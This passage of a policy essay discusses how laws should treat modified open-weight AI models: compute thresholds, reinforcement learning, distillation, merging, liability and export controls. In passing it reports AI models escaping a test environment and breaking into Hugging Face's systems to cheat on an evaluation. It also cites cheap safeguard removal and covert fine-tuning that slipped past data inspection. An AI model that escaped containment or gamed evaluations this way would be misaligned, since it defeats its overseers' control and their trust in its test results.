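In Case 3, this is 24 trillion tokens divided by 80 trillion, or 30%. The Commission justifies its relative threshold in a similar way. Training on a given amount of data takes more operations for a large model than for a small one, so the Commission lets people who modify large models use more operations.

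The guidelines also accept estimates based on hardware. These depend on utilisation, the share of peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another external study for the Joint Research Centre, puts utilisation at 20% to 60% for language model training. It compared hardware estimates with parameter estimates for 23 models and found an average difference of a factor of about 1.4. Earlier research cited in the study found differences of up to a factor of 2 when researchers had to guess some inputs.

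The standard formula adds a smaller error. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8×10^25 operations, about 6% less than the 4.06×10^25 from a more detailed calculation. A correction of that size would take DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 9.7×10^24 operations to just over the EU's threshold.

Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates and use their geometric mean. A large gap between the two could alert the regulator to missing compute. This would help the regulator check M's developer, but a modifier rarely knows what hardware the original developer used. If the modifier cannot make any estimate, the EU's much stricter substitute thresholds apply.

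### Counting reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, writing the attempts takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on them takes the usual six. Ignoring smaller items, such as running a model that scores the attempts, the total is:

2 × parameters × tokens generated + 6 × parameters × tokens trained on

Suppose the company in Case 2 trains on one attempt in ten. For each token generated, it uses 2 operations per parameter on generation and an average of 0.6 on training, so generation takes 77% of the compute. Only about 9.2×10^23 of the 4×10^24 operations go directly into changing the weights. If the law counted only those, Case 2 would fall just below the limit of 10^24 operations that Williams and colleagues suggest as a trigger for further checks.

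The imbalance can be much greater. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 540 times as many operations to choose each move (5.4×10^13) as to train on it (10^11).

Erben and colleagues would count the computation used to generate M's attempts during training. They include any computation that directly updates the final model's weights or creates training material specific to the model's current state. M's attempts meet the second condition because they reflect what M can do at that moment and would be less useful for training a different model.

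The EU guidelines are less clear about whether attempts in reinforcement learning count. The European Commission generally wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. A company that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, and reinforcement learning attempts seem similar. But this broad definition applies only to models with systemic risk and to deciding whether a model has systemic risk. For other models, the guidelines count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which might exclude the attempts.

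The difference could decide who is a provider. Suppose a company adds 3×10^24 operations of reinforcement learning to the smaller starting model from Case 4, and again trains on one attempt in ten. The one-third threshold for that model is 2×10^24 operations. The company exceeds it if the attempts count, but its total is only 6.9×10^23 if they do not.

Outsiders would also find it hard to estimate the compute used in this training from hardware. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining. Even someone who knew exactly how many chips a company had used for reinforcement learning, and for how long, would still have a fourfold range of compute estimates.

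### Synthetic data, failed runs and discarded branches

Published accounting rules differ on what else to include. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* gives the view of an industry group representing leading AI developers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a much broader count, mainly to make the figures harder to manipulate.

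| Does this compute count? | European Commission, systemic-risk test | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | Only if the data depend on the model in training | Not addressed | Yes |
| Failed experiments and discarded branches | No | No | No | Yes |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | Usually not | Not addressed | Yes, unless the teacher was already openly available |
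| Training done only to reduce risks | Yes | Yes | Not addressed | No |

The argument for leaving out failed runs is that they add nothing to the final weights. Engineers may learn from them, but they also learn from other companies' published research, and nobody counts the compute behind that. Casper and colleagues reply that narrow accounting lets a company leave out large parts of its development process. If the company in Case 2 abandoned two full-length runs before a third succeeded, the total would be 4×10^24 operations under the EU's method and 1.2×10^25 under Casper and colleagues' method.

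These amounts are large for the companies that train leading models. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up less than half of the research and development compute spending it examined. Counting everything could more than double a model's total. But experiments often inform several models, so someone would have to divide the compute among them. Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report, with reasons for each exclusion, that an auditor could check.

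Generating synthetic data usually takes less compute. In an extreme case, Microsoft's phi-4, it took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI staff wrote with members of Google DeepMind's policy team.

### Three modifiers in a row

Suppose three unrelated companies train M one after another, each starting from the weights the previous one published. Each spends $18 million to add 2.4×10^25 operations, or 12% of M's original compute. Together they add 7.2×10^25 operations, or 36%, which exceeds the EU's one-third threshold.

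| Rule | Does it add the shares together? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU one-third test | It does not say | No provider among the three, unless the shares are added |
| SB 1047, final version | Not when deciding who is a developer | Nobody reaches 3×10^25 operations |
| 15% proposal | Yes | The added compute counts once the second company brings it to 24% |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, if inherited compute counts | Yes, along with M's original compute | All three are frontier developers |
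| SB 53 and RAISE Act, if only own compute counts | No | None of the three is a frontier developer |
| Williams and colleagues' trigger of 10^24 | No | All three must show that their models are safe enough |

Only the 15% proposal addresses the point directly. The EU test compares the compute "used for the modification" with that of "the original model", which most naturally means that each company counts only its own work.

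Adding the shares, however, would make the third company responsible because it came last, even though it does no more training than the first. It would also have to find out what the other two did. Casper and colleagues note that records of where open models come from are often inconsistent, which is one reason they would not count the compute behind open resources. They suggest an exception for anything the same developer released within about six months before the new project began. Without it, a developer could publish a half-trained model and restart the count from zero.

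A law could require every modifier to publish a running total of compute with the weights, though one missing entry would make all the later totals wrong. A low limit on each company's own compute needs no record of earlier training. Each of these three companies uses 24 times the amount suggested by Williams and colleagues, so a limit set at that amount covers them all, whether or not they know about one another.

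The case is different if the three companies planned the work together. Under the EU guidelines, a consortium's coordinator is usually the provider of its model, but the consortium itself can be. A company is also the provider if it has a model developed on its behalf and puts it on the market, so hiring other companies to do part of the training would not reduce its share. Casper and colleagues treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. This leaves out informal arrangements, which New York's phrase "acting in concert" could cover. A regulator would still need evidence of a shared plan, because unrelated companies also build on each other's published models.

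### Merged models

Developers can merge models by combining their weights, for example by averaging them. This takes almost no compute. Suppose two companies each train a copy of M for another 4×10^25 operations, and a third company averages the weights of the two resulting models. Adding the two models' training totals gives 4.8×10^26 operations, but that counts M's original training twice. Erben and colleagues would count the shared training once and add the two later runs, for a total of 2.8×10^26.

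The European Commission also counts the compute behind merged weights toward a model's cumulative total, but its guidelines do not explain how the one-third test applies to a merger. If two companies each train M further and a third merges the results, the two training runs could total 8×10^25 operations, above M's threshold of 6.7×10^25, without either run reaching it alone. The merger itself takes hardly any compute. If each company counts only the compute it used, the merged model has no new provider.

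A full count can also overstate a merged model's abilities, which Erben and colleagues point out generally do not grow in proportion to the compute behind it. For a mixture-of-experts model built from separately trained models, they would count only the compute used to train the largest one. Ten models trained with 10^25 operations each would then count as 10^25, not 10^26. They acknowledge that developers could use this rule to hide compute, and would reconsider it if that happened.

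### Distillation and other forms of reuse

Some techniques make a model more capable without adding much to its official compute total. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how much training compute three of these techniques can save, using experiments that other researchers had designed for different purposes.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute |
|---|---|
| Distillation and other reuse of trained models | Up to about 10 times |
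| Model expansion | 20% to 76% |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer | About 100 times |

The tenfold figure for distillation is uncertain. It rests partly on examples of students up to ten times smaller than their teachers, but a smaller student may also be less capable. In a chart that Pistillo and Villalobos include, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Some of the larger savings come from reinforcement learning agents. In one experiment, new agents that learned from already trained ones caught up with agents trained from scratch in 9.6 times fewer steps. This result may not apply to large language models.

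Later work shows that the gap matters more now, but does not establish how large it is. According to Epoch AI, distillation is becoming standard practice among leading developers, and Meta used it to make the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one.

How much of the teacher's compute counts in the EU can depend on whether the training data is public. Suppose a company uses M to write 10 trillion tokens and trains a new model with 40 billion active parameters on them:

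- Training the student takes 6 × (4×10^10) × 10^13 = 2.4×10^24 operations.
- Generating the data takes 2 × (4.17×10^11) × 10^13 ≈ 8.3×10^24 operations.

If the data stays private, both figures count, and their total of 1.07×10^25 is just above the systemic-risk threshold. If the data is publicly available, only the first figure counts, because the European Commission reasons that developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text. M's original 2×10^26 operations do not count in either case.

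Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating any student model whose teacher model was above the threshold, or making the threshold about ten times lower for models that reuse others. New York briefly had a rule like the first in the original RAISE Act. The second would now nearly amount to lowering the threshold for everyone, because so many developers use distillation.

### Model expansion and extra compute at the time of use

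Model expansion means adding new parameters to a trained model and then training the larger model, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. The largest reduction in training compute, 76%, was for an image model. In the same experiments, the reductions were 39% and 60% for two language models that are tiny by current standards. If the 76% reduction held for a leading model, 2.4×10^25 operations could produce a model as capable as one that would otherwise take 10^26. Cumulative counting would include the training before and after the expansion, but the total would understate the model's capabilities.

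Extra compute spent when a model is used, such as writing many answers and choosing the best, doesn't count toward the training total. In one set of results that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, generating ten times as many answers improved a model's mathematics scores as much as five times more training compute would have. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. Other abilities usually stop improving after much smaller increases in compute per answer.

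One proposal is to convert the extra compute spent on each answer into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. This would be hard to apply to an open-weight model, because users decide how much compute to spend on each answer after the developer has released the model. The proposal's worked example also mistakenly treats a rise from 10^11 to 10^15 operations per answer as a factor of 1,000, when it is a factor of 10,000.

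Cost limits how much compute a service can use for each answer. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, using a thousand times more compute raises the cost to $10. Most popular services couldn't afford that, but someone who needed only a few answers to dangerous questions could.

Newer models are trained to reason at length and use extra compute when they answer. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably based on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and o1 scored 77%, although the additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Some of the improvement came from letting o1 think for longer.

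DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer example because the start and end scores come from the same training run. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about one-fifth as much compute as pretraining. A company that did the same training on someone else's model would stay below the EU's one-third threshold but exceed the 15% line.

### Compute as a first filter

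These gaps matter less if compute is only a first filter. Heim and Koessler want a threshold to show regulators which models might cause large-scale harm and to make companies put enough effort into understanding those risks. Epoch AI lists the problems with compute but similarly concludes that a threshold can help regulators choose which models to examine, because the most advanced abilities will probably continue to appear first in models trained with the most compute.

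Regulators also need a way to correct the filter's mistakes. In the EU, a company that contests its model's classification has to supply the evidence, and a panel of scientists can alert the Commission that it should designate a model below the threshold.

Because the Commission can designate such models, Erben and colleagues accept that the threshold will miss some, and they recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 operations. This increase would remove the presumption of systemic risk from the modified model in Case 4, and probably from Cursor's Composer 2.5. They think a threshold works best when it covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower thresholds for models made with compute-saving techniques, because they want the law to treat equally capable models alike.

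The filter argument is stronger for original models than for modified ones. Few companies can train a model as large as M, and a regulator can keep track of them all. Far more people can modify M, and the Commission cannot designate a model it has never heard of. But M is far above the threshold, so before its developer publishes the weights, a regulator can require the developer to test what further training with little compute, or much more compute per answer, would add.

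## Who should answer for a modified open model

Lawmakers who regulate modified models must also decide who has to test them, report on them and pay for any harm they do. Most existing and proposed rules use one threshold to decide both whether a modified model counts as new and who is responsible for it. SB 1047 would have moved most of the duties for a modified model from the original developer to the modifier at its threshold, and the EU's one-third test turns a modifier into a provider. Lawmakers could make the two decisions separately. They could treat the copy in Case 1 as the same model as M and still forbid people to remove its safeguards, or treat the Case 3 model as new and still require M's developer to share its test results.

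One common principle is that responsibility should follow control. According to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, model developers control training and release, product builders control which data and tools a model can reach, and users control deliberate misuse. An article from AEI, an American think tank, also starts from control but concludes that holding developers accountable for every later use is futile because they cannot control them all. The two positions are compatible. A developer controls the decision to publish but very little afterwards, so its responsibility depends on how much of a later harm it could have prevented by deciding differently.

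### The case for the original developer

When a modification is small, the argument for holding the original developer responsible is that the developer supplied most of the model's ability, could foresee what people would do with the weights, and was the only party that could have withheld or changed the release.

In Case 1, M's developer supplied nearly all of the ability, since the modifier only removed refusals. Case 2 is harder because M's developer did 98% of the training, but the modifier raised the share of simulated attacks completed from 20% to 45% in the invented test results. More than half of the final score therefore came from 2% of the compute, though the modifier could not have reached that score without M. Shares of compute are no use for dividing responsibility when both contributions were necessary. In Case 4, the claim is false because the modifier did three-quarters of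 the training.

Some modifications are also easier to foresee than others. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites May 2026 research showing that people can quickly remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and expects someone to do so as more capable models appear. Williams and colleagues point out that developers' terms often forbid users to get around safety features, and that some disclaim liability for modifications, which shows that those developers foresaw such changes.

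A developer can also carry out likely modifications itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but the cost rises quickly with their scale. Repeating Case 1 would cost M's developer $75. Trying ten modifications on the scale of Case 2 would cost $30 million, a fifth of what M cost to train, and repeating Case 3 once would cost $45 million. The developer also can't test a training method that someone invents a year after release.

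The claim about withholding the model is true until M is published. M's developer could also publish a different model, such as one trained without the most hazardous biology texts. But withholding M prevents little if an equally capable open model is already available. It prevents more if M is much more capable than other open models, because modifiers would then have to wait for a comparable one.

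Together these points give strong grounds for holding M's developer responsible in Case 1, and reasonable grounds in Case 2 if the duty covers only what affordable tests could have found. The grounds are weak in Cases 3 and 4.

### Whether this would ban open release

Critics object that any such duty would amount to a ban, because a developer who must pay for whatever anyone does with published copies is safe only if it publishes nothing. This is a good objection to liability for every outcome, but a much weaker one to a duty to take precautions before release, because a developer can finish those and then publish.

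An article in Tech Policy Press, written while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, proposed allowing release when developers could demonstrate that nobody could repurpose their models for misuse. No capable general model could meet that standard if it were applied literally, since a model that writes good software can also help write malicious software. A more practical rule would specify which modifier the developer must consider, such as one with $5 million and the methods known at the time. If M's developer tested for that modifier and reasonably judged the remaining risk acceptable, it could publish M and would have a good defence later.

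Supporters should admit that the rule would ban M's publication if it failed the test, although the developer could still sell access through a monitored service. Their justification is that mistakes are permanent because, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes, nobody can recall released weights.

Wrongly blocking a model can also do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Uren, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. The model helped it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

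In the United States, requiring a model to pass a test before publication also raises a constitutional problem. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that restricting open release would be a prior restraint (a government block on publication in advance), although they think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. In earlier licensing cases, courts have looked for short deadlines and quick judicial review.

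### The case for the modifier

The modifier chose the change, selected the data and has the finished weights, so it can test the new model before anyone else uses it. In Cases 2, 3 and 4 it is also a company with millions of dollars to spend. Williams and colleagues add that the modifier may find it easier to foresee the risks of specialised training. For example, a company that trains M to find flaws in software should expect it to become better at exploiting them.

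Direct duties would also let a regulator act against the company that created a danger. If the law bound only original developers, a developer that could not train on certain data might set up a subsidiary to do so after release. Williams and colleagues suggest holding whoever has economic control over the work responsible.

The main difficulty is the number and variety of modifiers. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year, though not all of them will have modified a model. Legal costs are hardest on small companies, which might leave the market or ignore the law. If thousands of modifiers had to write safety cases, regulators would have less time to read each one. Some modifiers also do not know that they have made a model more dangerous, since training on harmless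 data can weaken its refusals.

Malicious modifiers will ignore these duties, as criminals ignore most laws. A prohibition can still give prosecutors grounds to act before an attack, but it will not stop someone from fine-tuning a model in private for $75. Duties on modifiers are therefore a poor substitute for precautions by M's developer in Case 1.

There is little evidence yet of how much harm modified models do. In 2025, Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a harm and news reports rarely mention whether a model was modified. They recommend starting with voluntary guidance for everyone and duties for original developers, then adding duties for modifiers if enough harm still occurs. Waiting for evidence is sensible for fraud or fake images but riskier for biological weapons, where the first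 clear example could be the disaster that lawmakers wanted to prevent.

### Which duties are possible after publication

Williams and colleagues list duties that a law could place on original developers. Many become impractical once the weights are public. The table sorts the main duties.

| Duty of the original developer | Model offered through a service | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
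| Test what likely modifications would do | Possible | Possible, but only useful before publication |
| Leave a safety margin for modifications | Possible | Possible, but only before publication |
| Share information about abilities and limits | Possible | Possible |
| Forbid some modifications in the licence | Possible, and the developer can cut off offenders | Possible, but the developer has to find offenders and sue them |
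| Check who the customers are | Possible | Only at the first download, since people can pass copies on |
| Monitor further training and withdraw access | Possible | Impossible on other people's hardware |
| Limit the amount of further training | Possible | Impossible on other people's hardware |

Developers that offer fine-tuning through their own service don't have complete control over it either. According to an article in Lawfare, OpenAI can forbid customers to fine-tune its models on child sexual abuse material, but customers must put their data on OpenAI's servers, which gives them less privacy. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which researchers secretly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service to act on harmful instructions, using a method that got past inspection of the training data.

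Licence terms are more useful for honest modifiers than for dishonest ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers specify when a modifier is likely to go beyond the safety margin. For example, M's developer could state publicly that it had tested reinforcement learning costing up to $5 million. The company in Case 2 would then know that the tests covered a project of its size, and the company in Case 3 would know that it needed its own tests.

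A modifier's duties could include registering with a regulator, updating the original documentation, testing the modified model, adding safeguards, reporting incidents and adopting internal policies on matters such as copyright. Public weights do not prevent any of these. But if the modifier publishes its own version, adding safeguards and reporting incidents lose much of their value, because the next person can remove the safeguards and the modifier will not see most incidents.

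Registration is a small burden and would show regulators what modifiers are doing. Williams and colleagues give the example of requiring anyone who plans to modify a model above a compute threshold to register. For M, this would include the person in Case 1 and every company that wanted M to write in its house style, so regulators would probably need to set a minimum amount of further training as well. They would also need a separate rule for modifications that remove safeguards.

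### Courts, hosting platforms and cloud providers

Tort law, which lets people sue for harm caused by carelessness, already applies to both developers and modifiers. In principle, everyone must take reasonable care to avoid injuring others or damaging their property. Courts can apply this duty to dangers that legislators didn't foresee, and they act only when harm has occurred.

Suppose a criminal uses the copy from Case 1 to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues. The person who made the copy probably cannot pay, so the hospital would also sue M's developer. It would have to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the attack, but the developer would hold most of the evidence. Williams and colleagues mention a possible remedy, which is to presume that the developer is legally responsible unless it can rebut that presumption. They also suggest that official guidance could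 influence what courts regard as reasonable care, so even voluntary standards might have some legal effect.

M's licence might shift the cost of any damages to modifiers by requiring them to reimburse M's developer. That requirement would be useful against the company in Case 3 but not against the person in Case 1. Tort law is also slow to develop, and a developer cannot fully pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. Tort liability is a useful addition to duties before release, especially for ordinary harm, but a weak way to prevent a catastrophe.

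Hosting platforms are easier to find than modifiers. A platform such as Hugging Face could ask people who upload a model to name the starting model and the compute they added, and could remove copies advertised as answering any request. These steps would reduce casual use but would not affect copies that people share elsewhere or never publish. Williams and colleagues leave the question of hosts' duties to further research.

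Companies that run open models for customers have more control. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act, and the International Center for Law & Economics likewise points to cloud services, identity systems and monitoring. The size of the newest models adds to these companies' control. Kimi K3 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, so at one byte each the weights alone would fill the memory of about 38 A100 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. Most people who want to use it will have to rent access, though smaller models will still fit on private hardware.

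Cloud providers could also notice large training runs. Even at an A100's full rated speed, Case 3 would occupy about 24,000 chips for 13 weeks, and Case 2 about 1,600. Case 1 is too small for any provider to distinguish from ordinary business.

American export rules already use data centres in this way, though for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent significant amounts of compute to companies based in China and some other countries. The data centres must investigate their customers, including who owns them. The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), depends on where the customer is based. Applying a rule about modified models would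 also require knowing what the customer was training, which customers have good commercial reasons to keep private.

### Regulating large developers as companies

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the usual debate as a choice between regulating models and regulating their uses, and finds serious objections to both. Rules on use, for example, can be more burdensome than rules on models. Another approach is to regulate large AI developers as companies. A company might come under the law once its yearly spending on AI research reached a set amount, and would then need sound testing, security and release procedures for all its models.

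Such a law would not need to decide whether each further-trained version was a new model, and a company could not escape it by dividing one project into several training runs. California's SB 53 goes part of the way by requiring company-wide risk frameworks, but it covers only companies that train a frontier model. A test based on research spending would also leave out the banks and retailers that SB 53's revenue test might include.

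Under a spending threshold of $100 million a year, M's developer would be covered if it did most of M's $150 million of training in one year. None of the four modifications costs enough on its own for the company that made it to be covered, so the companies in Cases 2, 3 and 4 would be covered only if they spent heavily on other AI work. The approach suits large developers that constantly update their own models. Lawmakers would still need a rule for smaller companies that make one important modification to an open-weight model.

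### When the original developer is abroad

In 2026, the most capable open-weight models are Chinese. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, Artificial Analysis ranked it third among all models, open and closed, according to Uren. A law can cover foreign developers, as the EU AI Act does when they offer models in the EU, but a regulator will struggle to inspect or fine a company that has no staff or money in its territory. It could not force such a company to test, before publishing the weights, what modifiers might do with them.

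Governments can test published weights themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute compared Chinese open-weight models from April 2026 with the best closed models and found them four to seven months behind, depending on the ability measured. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* that Chinese models should face the same mandatory safety testing as any other. Testing after publication cannot keep the weights private, but the results could warn hosts and honest modifiers.

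The table shows who could do most about each modification, depending on whether a regulator can reach the original developer.

| | Original developer within reach | Original developer out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: $75 to remove refusals | The original developer, by testing without refusals before release | Hosts, if the modifier publishes the copy |
| Case 2: $3 million of reinforcement learning | Both the original developer and the modifier | The modifier, with less information |
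| Case 3: $45 million of continued pretraining | Mainly the modifier | The modifier, with less information |
| Case 4: heavy training of a smaller model | The modifier | The modifier |

Losing the original developer matters most in Case 1, where nobody else can do much. It makes little difference in Case 4. Cursor's Composer models are built on a Chinese model, but Cursor is an American company and did most of the training, so American regulators could hold it responsible for the result.

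### The American dispute over open weights

Kimi K3 also set off a political dispute. In the days before its weights were released, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of secretly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that sanctions were possible, as were additions to the Entity List of foreign organisations to which American companies generally need a licence to export controlled goods. Reports suggested that officials might also ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

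Technology companies replied on 24 July with an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, and Microsoft eventually counted more than 270. They argued that open weights strengthen competition and American leadership. They also argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while open models let many researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The letter defended distillation as a widely used technique and called for targeted measures against unlawful copying (later copy published by Microsoft, 2026).

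OpenAI signed later. Its president, Greg Brockman, had already told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

Anthropic published its position on 27 July, in which Amodei denied ever advocating a ban and argued that a ban would not stop misuse, because the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Amodei instead called for keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, while exempting less capable ones.

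The two sides therefore agree that the government should not ban open weights, but they disagree about whether openness makes AI safer. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers will gain more than defenders, particularly in biology, where releasing a virus could be much faster than producing a vaccine. The Hugging Face investigation is a real example of the signatories' point about defence, but it concerns cybersecurity and does not address the risk in biology. Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

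Banning American companies from using Chinese weights would be a poor way to control modifications. It would stop companies like Cursor, which regulators can reach, and leave everyone else free to download the same files. Shutting down American open-weight work would have a similar weakness because, according to an August 2026 article in Just Security, it would send users around the world to Chinese models.

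Mandatory testing fits the problem better. A 2026 article in Tech Policy Press supports the campaign against a ban but opposes exempting open models from requirements to reduce risk. Amodei's statement does not specify who would test a modified copy. If every version of a sufficiently capable model needed its own test before release, the person in Case 1 would have to arrange one. Amodei thinks testing must be global to work, and hopes China would cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten it too.

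### What export controls can do

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that export controls required it to have a licence to provide two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it turned both models off for all customers. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

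The legal basis for this order is doubtful. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, letting someone use a hosted model may not count as an export, since the Commerce Department has held that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Sending someone a file of weights is much closer to an ordinary export.

Once the weights are public, though, nobody can turn them off. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control at publication and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is the supply of chips, and the November rule on data centres extends control to rented compute. These measures could make it harder for a Chinese company to train the next Kimi or carry out a project like Case 3, but they would not affect Case 1.

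Export controls on weights also would not keep out Chinese models such as Kimi K3, because they restrict only what leaves the United States. Putting Moonshot AI on the Entity List would limit what American companies could supply to it, but would not in itself stop anyone from downloading its model. For American models, another article in Just Security warns that controls would destroy open access by forcing developers to check users' identities, and would do little about misuse inside the country. The November rule also formally rescinded the Biden administration's export framework, including its percentage test for further training of open models.

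China has better access to the relevant companies. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

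If China adopts the draft, people could presumably keep modifying Kimi K3 because its weights are already public. A successor might need a licence before release, and the Chinese government could then require tests of what modifiers could do with it. The draft's simplified procedure suggests that China wants most open releases to continue.
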